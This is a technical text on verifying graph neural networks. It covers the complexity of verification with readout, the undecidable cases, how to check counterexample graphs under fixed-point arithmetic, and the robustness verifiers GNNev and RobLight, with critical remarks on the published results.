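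Replacing $\mathrm{agg}$ with $\mathrm{agg}_\forall$ gives operators for the whole graph, written $\Box_g$ and $\Diamond_g$. One example in the paper concerns communities of people and animals, where edges mean "has", $x_0$ marks animals and $x_1$ marks humans:

$$x_1 = 1 \ \wedge\ \mathrm{agg}_\forall(x_0) - 2\,\mathrm{agg}_\forall(x_1) \ge 0 \ \wedge\ \Diamond_g^{\ge 5}\big(x_0 = 1 \wedge \Box\,\neg(x_1 = 1)\big)$$

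This describes a human in a community with at least twice as many animals as humans and at least five animals without an owner. (The paper uses "more than" in both places, which would need thresholds of 1 and 6.) No first-order formula can express this property.

### Solving for types of vertices

The procedure works out how many vertices of each type the graph needs, instead of building the graph vertex by vertex. A type, which Chernobrovkin and colleagues call a Hintikka set, assigns a value to every subexpression of the formula. The values of constants, sums, multiples and activations must be consistent with one another. The values of $\mathrm{agg}$ and $\mathrm{agg}_\forall$ are unconstrained at first, because they depend on other vertices.

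1. List all types. For a formula of size $|\varphi|$ and $n$-bit numbers, there are at most $2^{n|\varphi|}$.
2. For each type $H$, introduce two unknown sets: $X_H$ contains the vertices of type $H$, and $S_H$ contains the successors that each of them will have. Every vertex must belong to exactly one $X_H$.
3. Let $X_{\vartheta = k'}$ be the set of vertices whose type gives $\vartheta$ the value $k'$. For every non-empty type $H$ that contains $\mathrm{agg}(\vartheta) = k$, require
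$$\sum_{k'} |S_H \cap X_{\vartheta = k'}| \times k' = k.$$
4. If some vertex has a type that contains $\mathrm{agg}_\forall(\vartheta) = k$, require
$$\sum_{k'} |X_{\vartheta = k'}| \times k' = k.$$
5. Require that at least one vertex has a type that makes the original formula true, and look for sets that satisfy all the constraints.

The constraints belong to a version of QFBAPA, the logic of sets and their sizes, in which all arithmetic follows the machine's rules.

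One type for the claim about marked vertices has $x = 1$, $\mathrm{agg}(x) = 1$, $\mathrm{agg}_\forall(x) = 1$ and $y = 0$. If it is the only type in use, step 3 requires one marked successor and step 4 requires one marked vertex in total. The solution is $X_H = S_H = \{v\}$. Drawing an edge from every vertex in $X_H$ to every vertex in $S_H$ turns a solution into a graph, and here it gives $v$ an edge to itself. If both sums are 2 instead, the graph has two marked vertices, each with an edge to itself and to the other.

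In these graphs, all vertices of the same type have the same successors. This restriction doesn't rule out any satisfiable formula. In any graph, we can choose one vertex of each type and make all others of that type point to its successors instead of their own. Each vertex still receives the same sums, because these are part of its type, and the readout stays the same because we don't add or remove vertices.

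The proof sketch in the paper puts the successors of *all* vertices of type $H$ into $S_H$, which does not always satisfy step 3. If two vertices of type $H$ each have one marked successor, and these successors are different, $S_H$ would contain two marked vertices although the type requires one. Using only the successors of one chosen vertex of type $H$ fixes this.

The procedure also assumes that numbers saturate rather than wrap around, that the network adds values in a fixed order, sorted by size, and that multiplying a count by a value gives the same result as adding the value repeatedly. Chernobrovkin and colleagues note that the last assumption is false for floating-point numbers, and it can fail for fixed-point numbers too. For example, if the largest representable number is 7, ten copies of ½ add up to 5, but the count of ten overflows.

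### From PSPACE to NEXPTIME

Satisfiability for this version of QFBAPA is in NP, but the constraints can be exponentially longer than the qL formula because there can be exponentially many types. Searching for a counterexample is therefore in NEXPTIME, and proving that a property holds is in coNEXPTIME. Both bounds hold for any activation function computable in time exponential in the bit width.

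Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that the problem is also NEXPTIME-hard, using a tiling problem. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each side, and sides that touch must have the same colour. Given some tile types and a bottom row, the task is to decide whether the tiles can fill a $2^n \times 2^n$ torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges are joined.

The formula describes a graph with one vertex per square. Since qL has only one kind of edge, extra vertices between the squares indicate whether a step goes north or east. It is hard to ensure that going north and then east leads to the same vertex as going east and then north. Otherwise the two routes could end at different tiles for the same square. If the formula gives each square's vertex its coordinates in binary and every pair of coordinates occurs, limiting the number of these vertices to $2^n \times 2^n$ makes each pair occur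 exactly once, so the two routes must meet. Only readout can impose this limit, because without readout the graph could unroll into a tree in which the routes never meet.

For $n = 10$, the smallest model has more than a million vertices. Without readout, a model that large would not be a problem, and verification is only PSPACE-complete.

Mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME is larger than NP. Most expect it to be larger than PSPACE too, but no one has proved this. The reduction needs numbers with at least $2n$ bits to let the network count the squares, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is at a fixed width such as 8 bits. Without readout, three bits were enough for PSPACE-hardness.

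### Searching only small graphs

Users usually want a small counterexample, so one can limit the search to graphs with at most $N$ vertices. If $N$ is written in unary, the problem is NP-complete, and the graph itself serves as a short certificate. A search that finds no counterexample proves the property only for graphs up to that size.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype that translates a trained network into C code, adds the input and output conditions, and passes the result to ESBMC, a program checker based on an SMT solver. The prototype supports only activation functions that the solver can encode efficiently. On random graphs, even going from one vertex to two greatly increased the verification time. Each new vertex adds unknown features, sums and ReLU cases. The number of possible edge sets also grows, from 2 for one vertex to 16 for two and about 34 million for five.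 The researchers describe the tool as a baseline for later work.

They also tested whether quantization makes these networks less accurate. They trained models with eight different activation functions and then converted the weights to 8-bit integers without retraining. They evaluated 9,000 models on random graphs with five vertex colours and 80 on a benchmark of protein interactions. In the random-graph task, the simplest label depends on how many blue vertices a vertex has no edge to. This number is a readout minus an aggregation, as in the network for marked vertices.

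Quantization generally changed the accuracy by no more than 1%. On the protein data, the researchers also tried widths down to 2 bits. Performance held down to 6 bits and dropped markedly at 5 bits and below. So low-precision networks with readout are accurate enough to be worth verifying. But the decision procedure does not cover the tested models, because they still stored activations as floating-point numbers between operations.

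### Unbounded whole numbers

Adding the count $\#_g\varphi$, the number of vertices in the whole graph that satisfy $\varphi$, lets the logic K# for truncated-ReLU networks also handle readout. For example, $\#_g\varphi = \#_g\top$ means that $\varphi$ is true at every vertex. In the table below, networks on directed graphs sum only over successors, apart from the readout.

| Activation | Directed, no readout | Directed, with readout | Undirected, with readout |
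|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU, integer weights | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

Benedikt and colleagues left open the case of truncated ReLU with readout on directed graphs. Chernobrovkin and colleagues solved it for integer weights. Decidability extends to fractional weights because Benedikt and colleagues' translation of networks into logic also covers readout. This translation does not extend the NEXPTIME bound, since the resulting formula may be exponentially longer than the network.

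We can again solve for types, which now record only which subformulas are true. This works because the edges out of one vertex do not affect the sums at any other vertex, so we can choose the successors for each type separately. The same argument does not apply to undirected graphs, where every edge counts in the sums at both ends.

### How a graph can encode 2 × 3 = 6

Edges that count at both ends are enough to express multiplication, and with it Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem about equations from the previous section. The reduction comes from Benedikt and colleagues, and Schwarzentruber restates it in K# for undirected graphs. It represents the value of each unknown by the number of vertices with a certain tag. For the equation $c = a \cdot b$ with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 6$, the graph looks like this:

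| Tag | Vertices | Condition at each vertex |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | has as many $c$-neighbours as there are $b$-vertices in the whole graph, here 3 |
| $b$ | 3 | none |
| $c$ | 6 | has exactly one $a$-neighbour |

Now count the edges between $a$-vertices and $c$-vertices. From the $a$ side there are $2 \times 3$, and from the $c$ side there are $6 \times 1$. These are the same edges, so the number of $c$-vertices must be the product. In K# with global counts, the two conditions are

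$$\Box_g\big[(p_a \to \#p_c = \#_g p_b) \ \wedge\ (p_c \to \#p_a = 1)\big].$$

For $c = a + b$, each $a$-vertex or $b$-vertex has exactly one $c$-neighbour, and each $c$-vertex has exactly one neighbour tagged $a$ or $b$, which pairs the $c$-vertices with the $a$- and $b$-vertices. The unknowns in a sum must be different, because for $c = a + a$ the same conditions would give $c = a$. For $a = 1$, the formula requires exactly one $a$-vertex.

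When there are several equations, each gets its own set of vertices so that their edges do not interfere. The formula also requires each unknown to have the same number of vertices in every set. The formula then has a model exactly when the equations have a solution in natural numbers, so no algorithm can decide satisfiability.

On a directed graph, the conditions no longer enforce the product. Both $a$-vertices could point to the same three $c$-vertices, because the network cannot count a vertex's incoming edges. Each $c$-vertex could meet its own condition with an unrelated edge to one of the $a$-vertices, so the graph would satisfy all the conditions with 3 $c$-vertices instead of $2 \times 3$. If the network can also sum over predecessors, it can count incoming edges and the reduction works again.

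ReLU makes the problem undecidable even without sums over predecessors, because a vertex can store a large number and pass it to the readout. Schwarzentruber's construction computes 6 as $2 + 2 + 2$, like the one in the previous section, but it uses a readout instead of the sum over the root's neighbours, so the graph needs no edges. Each of the three vertices marked for $b$ has a feature $y$ equal to the readout for $a$, which is 2, and every other vertex has $y = 0$.

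In this version, $y$ is an input feature that can be any whole number. If inputs can only be 0 or 1, the first layer can compute $y$ by counting successors tagged $a$. Each marked vertex then has edges to both $a$-vertices, and each equation needs its own tags. Truncated ReLU would reduce each stored 2 to 1, making the total 3 instead of 6.

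## Checking and judging a counterexample graph

When a verifier finds an open branch, it returns a graph, and the first step is to run the deployed network on it. If the graph violates the property, it is worth finding out which parts matter and whether such a graph could occur in practice.

### Running the deployed network

The test should use the same program, number format and order of addition as the deployed network. It should also check the input condition with this setup, since a sum in the condition can overflow too.

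Suppose the spam network runs on the 32-bit fixed-point machine from the earlier example, which stores four decimal places, and that the machine rounds products down. Consider the claim that $y_1 \le 0.8$ whenever $x_1 \le 100.01$. A verifier that computes with real numbers finds the counterexample $x_1 = 100.01$, because $100.01/125 = 0.80008$. The machine computes $1{,}000{,}100 \times 80 / 10{,}000 = 8000.8$, rounds this down to 8000, and outputs 0.8. If the machine keeps 64 bits of each product, the claim is true on it even though it is false for the ideal network.

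To find the cause of a mismatch, one can evaluate the network a second time, using the verifier's own arithmetic without rounding errors.

| Violation in the verifier's arithmetic? | Violation in the deployed network? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The counterexample is genuine. |
| yes | no | The two kinds of arithmetic disagree on this graph. The property may or may not hold for the deployed network. |
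| no | no | The verifier made an error, or the formula does not match the network. |
| no | yes | The counterexample is genuine, but only by luck, because the same kind of error occurred. |

In the second case, the user can ask for a violation with a margin, such as $y_1 > 0.81$ instead of $y_1 > 0.8$, so that a small rounding error cannot remove the violation. In the last two cases, the verifier's proofs are also suspect, because an error that produces a false alarm could also wrongly close a branch.

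Running the network on a returned counterexample can expose a false alarm, but it cannot reveal a counterexample that the verifier missed. For example, on a machine with 32-bit products, the network misses the account with 2700 messages, but a verifier that uses real numbers would never return that account.

### Removing what does not matter

In the tableau's counterexample for the spam network, the root is enough to refute the claim that $y_1 \ge 0.9$ without the four successors, because it has $x_1 = 100$, which gives $y_1 = 0.8$.

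A program can find such simplifications. It deletes one vertex or edge, runs the network again, and keeps the deletion if the smaller graph is still a counterexample. It repeats this until no single deletion works. Every remaining part is then necessary in that graph, but there may still be a smaller counterexample with different features.

For the one-layer network in the logic K#, the tableau could return either two successors with both features or four successors with one feature each. Removing any of the four leaves a graph that is no longer a counterexample, so deleting successors cannot produce the smaller graph. One can find the smallest graph by running the verifier with a limit of zero successors per vertex, then one, and so on until it finds a counterexample. This minimises the number of successors at a vertex, so networks with several layers would need a limit on the total number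 of vertices.

The smallest counterexample is not always the most useful. For example, if $x_1$ means "carbon" and $x_2$ means "hydrogen", no atom can be both, so the smallest graph that makes sense is the one with four successors.

Deletion also doesn't show how general the fault is. For the spam network, a verifier can prove that $y_1 < 0.9$ whenever $100 \le x_1 < 112.5$, whatever the account's friends do. That range is more useful for repairing the network than one account with exactly 100 messages.

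### Conditions on the neighbours

Sälzer and colleagues define the verification problem so that the input condition applies only to the root. Other vertices can have any features that the number format allows, including a negative number of messages, unless the user adds formulas about them.

Take the claim "if $\mathrm{agg}(x_1) \ge 1000$, then $y_2 \ge 1.2$", where $y_2 = \mathrm{agg}(x_1)/1000$ and an account has at most five successors. A single friend who sends 1000 messages per minute refutes it, since $y_2 = 1$. The user may object that no account in the network sends more than 200. To exclude such friends, we add the condition

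$$\mathrm{agg}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 200)\big) = 0.$$

Each term in this sum is the amount by which a successor exceeds 200 messages, or 0 if it does not. In exact arithmetic, the sum is 0 only if no successor exceeds 200. Five successors can then send at most 1000 messages in total, so reaching 1000 requires five successors that send exactly 200 each. The output is still 1, and the claim is false for a graph that the user would accept.

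If we lower the cap to 199, the total is at most 995 and no graph meets the input condition. A verifier would then report that the property holds, but only because there are no graphs to check. It is therefore worth testing separately whether the input condition is satisfiable.

Overflow can hide violations of the cap. Suppose the 32-bit machine wraps around on overflow, and four successors have 107,574.1824 messages each while a fifth has 200. Each of the four exceeds the cap by 107,374.1824, which the machine stores as $2^{30}$. These four excesses add up to $2^{32}$, which wraps around to 0, so the condition holds on the machine. The sum of $x_1$ wraps around to exactly 1000, and $y_2$ is 1. The graph therefore passes the test on the deployed network, although four of its accounts have more than 500 times as many messages as the cap allows. Saturating sums prevent this, because a saturating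 sum of non-negative numbers stays positive once any of them is positive.

Using truncated ReLU instead of ReLU fixes the cap, as in the earlier conditions against overflow. But large negative values can still wrap around. For example, if four successors each send a message of −107,100, the machine sum is 1096.7296, which gives $y_2 \approx 1.10$. So we again need the second condition, $\mathrm{agg}(\mathrm{truncReLU}(-x_1)) = 0$, to exclude negative values.

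These conditions reach no further than a node's direct successors. In a two-layer network, the successors of those successors also affect the output, and capping their values requires a nested condition such as $\mathrm{agg}(\mathrm{agg}(\mathrm{truncReLU}(x_1 - 200))) = 0$.

### When a tree is enough

The tableaux for networks without readout build trees, but real networks of accounts contain cycles. On directed graphs, the search still finds a counterexample if one exists, because any counterexample can be unravelled into a tree that is also a counterexample, as in modal logic.

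To unravel a graph $G$ from a vertex $u$ for a network with $L$ layers, we create one tree vertex for each path of at most $L$ steps that starts at $u$. Each tree vertex gets the features of the vertex where its path ends, and its successors are the tree vertices whose paths extend its path by one edge. We can show by induction that after $t$ layers, every tree vertex at depth at most $L - t$ has the same vector as the vertex of $G$ that it copies.

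- Before the first layer, this is true because we copied the features.
- Each further layer uses a vertex's own vector and those of its successors. A tree vertex at depth at most $L - t$ has one successor for each successor of its original, at depth at most $L - t + 1$. By the induction hypothesis, all these vectors were correct after $t - 1$ layers, so the new vector is correct after $t$.

The root is therefore correct after $L$ layers. The argument works for sums, maximum and mean. If the machine's sums depend on the order of addition, the tree must also keep the order of the successors.

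The two-layer example from the beginning had the edges $u \to v$, $u \to w$, $v \to w$ and $w \to u$. Unravelling it from $u$ gives a tree with five vertices: $u$, its successors $v$ and $w$, a copy $w'$ below $v$ and a copy $u'$ below $w$.

| | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | $w'$ | $u'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

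In the original graph, $u$ also ends with 4. The copy $u'$ is wrong after the first layer because it has no successors and gets 0 instead of 4. In the second layer, this error reaches $w$, which should also have 4. It would reach the root in a third layer, so a three-layer network needs a tree one level deeper.

Colour refinement describes exactly what these networks can distinguish. Schwarzentruber's notes cover it under the name 1-WL (for Weisfeiler and Lehman). Each vertex starts with a colour that represents its features. After each round, two vertices share a colour only if they shared one before and have equally many successors of each colour. In the example, $v$ and $w$ start with the same colour but get different colours in the first round, because the successor of $v$ has a 1 and the successor of $w$ has a 0.

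Vertices with the same colour after $L$ rounds get the same output from every $L$-layer GNN without readout, by the same induction as above. Conversely, if the features are 0 or 1 and two vertices get different colours after some round, then some formula of graded modal logic is true at one and false at the other. Every such formula has an equivalent GNN, so some GNN gives the two vertices different outputs.

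Colour refinement can also test whether a counterexample is realistic. If a vertex in the user's own data has the same colour as the counterexample's root after $L$ rounds, the network makes the same mistake on that vertex. An exact match is unlikely when features are precise measurements, but more likely when there are only a few yes-or-no features.

### When edges run both ways

Edges that represent friendships or chemical bonds have no direction. A GNN treats each such edge as two directed edges, so each vertex also receives values from the vertex above it in the tree. A tableau that ignores this can return a false counterexample for any network with at least two layers.

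Suppose that $x$ is 1 for marked vertices and 0 for the others, and that the network computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{agg}(x)), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{agg}(h)).$$

The claim is that $y \ge 1$ at every marked vertex with at least one neighbour. On directed graphs, a marked root with one unmarked successor is a counterexample, because the successor has $h = 0$ and the root gets $y = 0$. If the edge runs both ways, the successor receives the root's 1, so the successor has $h = 1$ and the root gets $y = 1$. The claim holds for every undirected graph, since each neighbour of a marked vertex has $h \ge 1$.

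Unravelling has to change too. If $u$ and $v$ are joined by one undirected edge, the paths of up to two steps from $u$ are $u$, $uv$ and $uvu$. These paths form a chain of three vertices. If the chain's edges run both ways, its middle vertex has two neighbours, whereas $v$ had one. With only $u$ marked, the network outputs 1 on the original graph and 2 at the end of the chain.

For undirected graphs without self-loops, we can avoid this by leaving out paths that go straight back along the edge they just used. The neighbours of each tree vertex then match those of its original, with one above it and the rest below. So trees are still enough without a readout, but the tableau must include the parent's values in each child's sums. If a tool supports only directed graphs, the user should add the reverse of every edge in its counterexample before running the network. A proof from such a tool also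 holds for undirected graphs if it covers all directed graphs, since these include the graphs in which every edge has a reverse edge. Any limit on the number of successors must also count the parent.

### Searching near a known graph

A different way to get realistic counterexamples is to start from a real graph and allow only small changes. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, present a verifier of this kind called GNNev. The vertices stay fixed, and the user chooses what may change:

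- a set of "fragile" edges that an attacker may add or delete
- a limit on the number of changed edges, both in total and at each vertex
- a range for each feature of each vertex

Robustness verification checks whether any permitted change to a given graph alters the network's answer. The problem is decidable even for ReLU networks with real weights, on directed and undirected graphs, because the number of vertices is fixed and the changes are limited. But a proof of robustness covers only the permitted changes to one graph, while a closed tableau covers all graphs that meet the input condition.

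GNNev has a yes-or-no variable for each fragile edge and passes the constraints to Gurobi. It starts with only the last layer and uses precomputed bounds for the values that enter it. If these constraints have no solution, the network is robust. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and solves again. Only a solution that covers all layers counts as a counterexample. Starting from the last layer often avoids encoding the outer part of the neighbourhood, which contains most of the vertices.

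The limit on changes makes the bounds tighter. Suppose a vertex has five neighbours with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an attacker can delete any two of these edges. Three neighbours must remain, so their sum is at least $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. Without the limit, the sum could be 0. GNNev was the first exact verifier to support max and mean aggregation as well as sum, and Liu and colleagues derive similar bounds for max and mean.

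The tests used three-layer networks, one processor core and a limit of 300 seconds per query. The table compares GNNev with SCIP-MPNN, an earlier exact verifier that supports only sum aggregation and edge deletion. An attacker could delete up to two edges. Cora and CiteSeer are citation networks in which the GNN classifies single vertices, while MUTAG and ENZYMES contain small molecular graphs, each of which the GNN classifies as a whole.

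| Dataset | Vertices per graph | Queries | GNNev solved | Average time | SCIP-MPNN solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 5.1 s | 2,708 | 13.9 s |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 3,312 | 3,312 | 6.8 s | 3,307 | 9.6 s |
| MUTAG | 17.9 | 188 | 185 | 37.9 s | 167 | 111.6 s |
| ENZYMES | 32.6 | 600 | 495 | 106.2 s | 491 | 121.5 s |

The averages appear to leave out queries that neither tool solved. The small graphs are harder because every vertex affects the answer, while a query about one vertex involves only its surroundings. With five deletions on ENZYMES, GNNev solved only 152 queries and SCIP-MPNN solved 35.

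In this comparison, both tools checked only whether one particular wrong class could score higher than the correct one. When GNNev checked all classes on Cora, it took an average of 7.8 seconds with sum aggregation, 19.8 with maximum and 32.1 with mean.

Liu and colleagues also used two fraud datasets, Amazon with 11,944 vertices and Yelp with 45,954. From each, they sampled 1000 vertices that had at most 200 other vertices within three steps. When testing edge additions on the vertex-classification datasets, they made only one randomly chosen missing edge per vertex fragile, so a "robust" verdict there does not rule out an attack that adds some other edge.

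Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general-purpose solver with a branching search of their own. Their tool, RobLight, handles the same three aggregations and both kinds of graph, but it changes only edges and keeps the features fixed. It marks every fragile edge as unknown and then runs two quick tests:

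1. It gives all unknown edges their original status and runs the network. If the answer is wrong, it has found a counterexample.
2. It computes bounds on the output that hold however the unknown edges turn out. If the right class must win, it closes the branch.

If neither test settles a branch, RobLight picks an unknown edge and splits the branch into two cases, one with the edge and one without it. This is close to a proof tableau whose rules decide edges instead of ReLUs. As printed, the second test has its comparison reversed and would close a branch when the correct class must lose. It should require the lower bound for the correct class to be at least as high as the upper bound for every other class.

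RobLight can also compute the robustness radius, which is the largest number of edge changes that never alters the answer. The smallest counterexample therefore has one more edge change than the radius. The underlying problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network. Liu and colleagues report that RobLight outperforms GNNev but, unlike solver-based methods, cannot produce certificates of its verdicts.

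The two tools also treat ties differently. GNNev counts a tie between the right class and another as a violation, but RobLight requires the other class to have a strictly higher score. If the deployed network breaks ties in favour of the right class, a counterexample from GNNev may not change the network's answer.

A small change to a graph may be unrealistic. In MUTAG, GNNev found that adding or deleting a single bond could make the network wrongly predict a chemical property, but the altered graphs were not valid molecules. In the Amazon dataset, username length is a feature that a fraudster can easily change. Allowing lengths from 1 to 10 could change the mean-aggregating network's answer for 29.1% of the vertices tested.

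### Violations that are not mistakes

A counterexample can be genuine and close to a real input without showing a fault, because the change may also alter the right answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often this happens with image classifiers. In one case, α,β-CROWN altered an image of a 0 until the network classified it as a 6, but the altered image did look like a 6. The researchers call a counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would accept the network's new label.

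Since no expert could inspect thousands of images, they used an ensemble of other neural networks instead. It had nine classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 13 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of object photographs. They accepted a label if at least three of the MNIST classifiers or four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers assigned it. They then checked the ensemble's results by hand for one network per dataset.

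| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples from all three networks | 3,320 | 2,231 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 190 (5.7%) | 75 (3.4%) |
| Counterexamples in the part checked by hand | 695 | 615 |
| False positives there, according to the ensemble | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives there, according to the researchers | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The percentages in the table follow from the published counts. Afzal and colleagues report rates of 6.9% and 1.95% for the two datasets, but these match only the part they checked by hand. They also report 12.86% for the manual check on MNIST, but their counts give 11.4%.

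The ensemble was a poor substitute for human judgment. On MNIST, it missed 44 of the 79 false positives that the researchers found, and it rejected 13 counterexamples that they considered real mistakes. Networks trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, in which case the ensemble would accept those mistakes as correct.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property itself, so that the verifier had to find an altered image whose label the ensemble did not accept for the original image. On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, 22 of the 682 counterexamples (3.2%) were false positives. The verifier proved the property for 307 images, up from 294. Some false positives remained, partly because an altered image can resemble a digit that the original did not.

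People often cannot judge a counterexample graph by looking at it, and the right answer may depend on which feature or edge changed. A longer username does not make a fraudulent account honest, so a network that changes its answer because of one has made a mistake. Removing a bond from a molecule can produce a different substance, and a chemist would have to determine whether it still has the property the network predicts.
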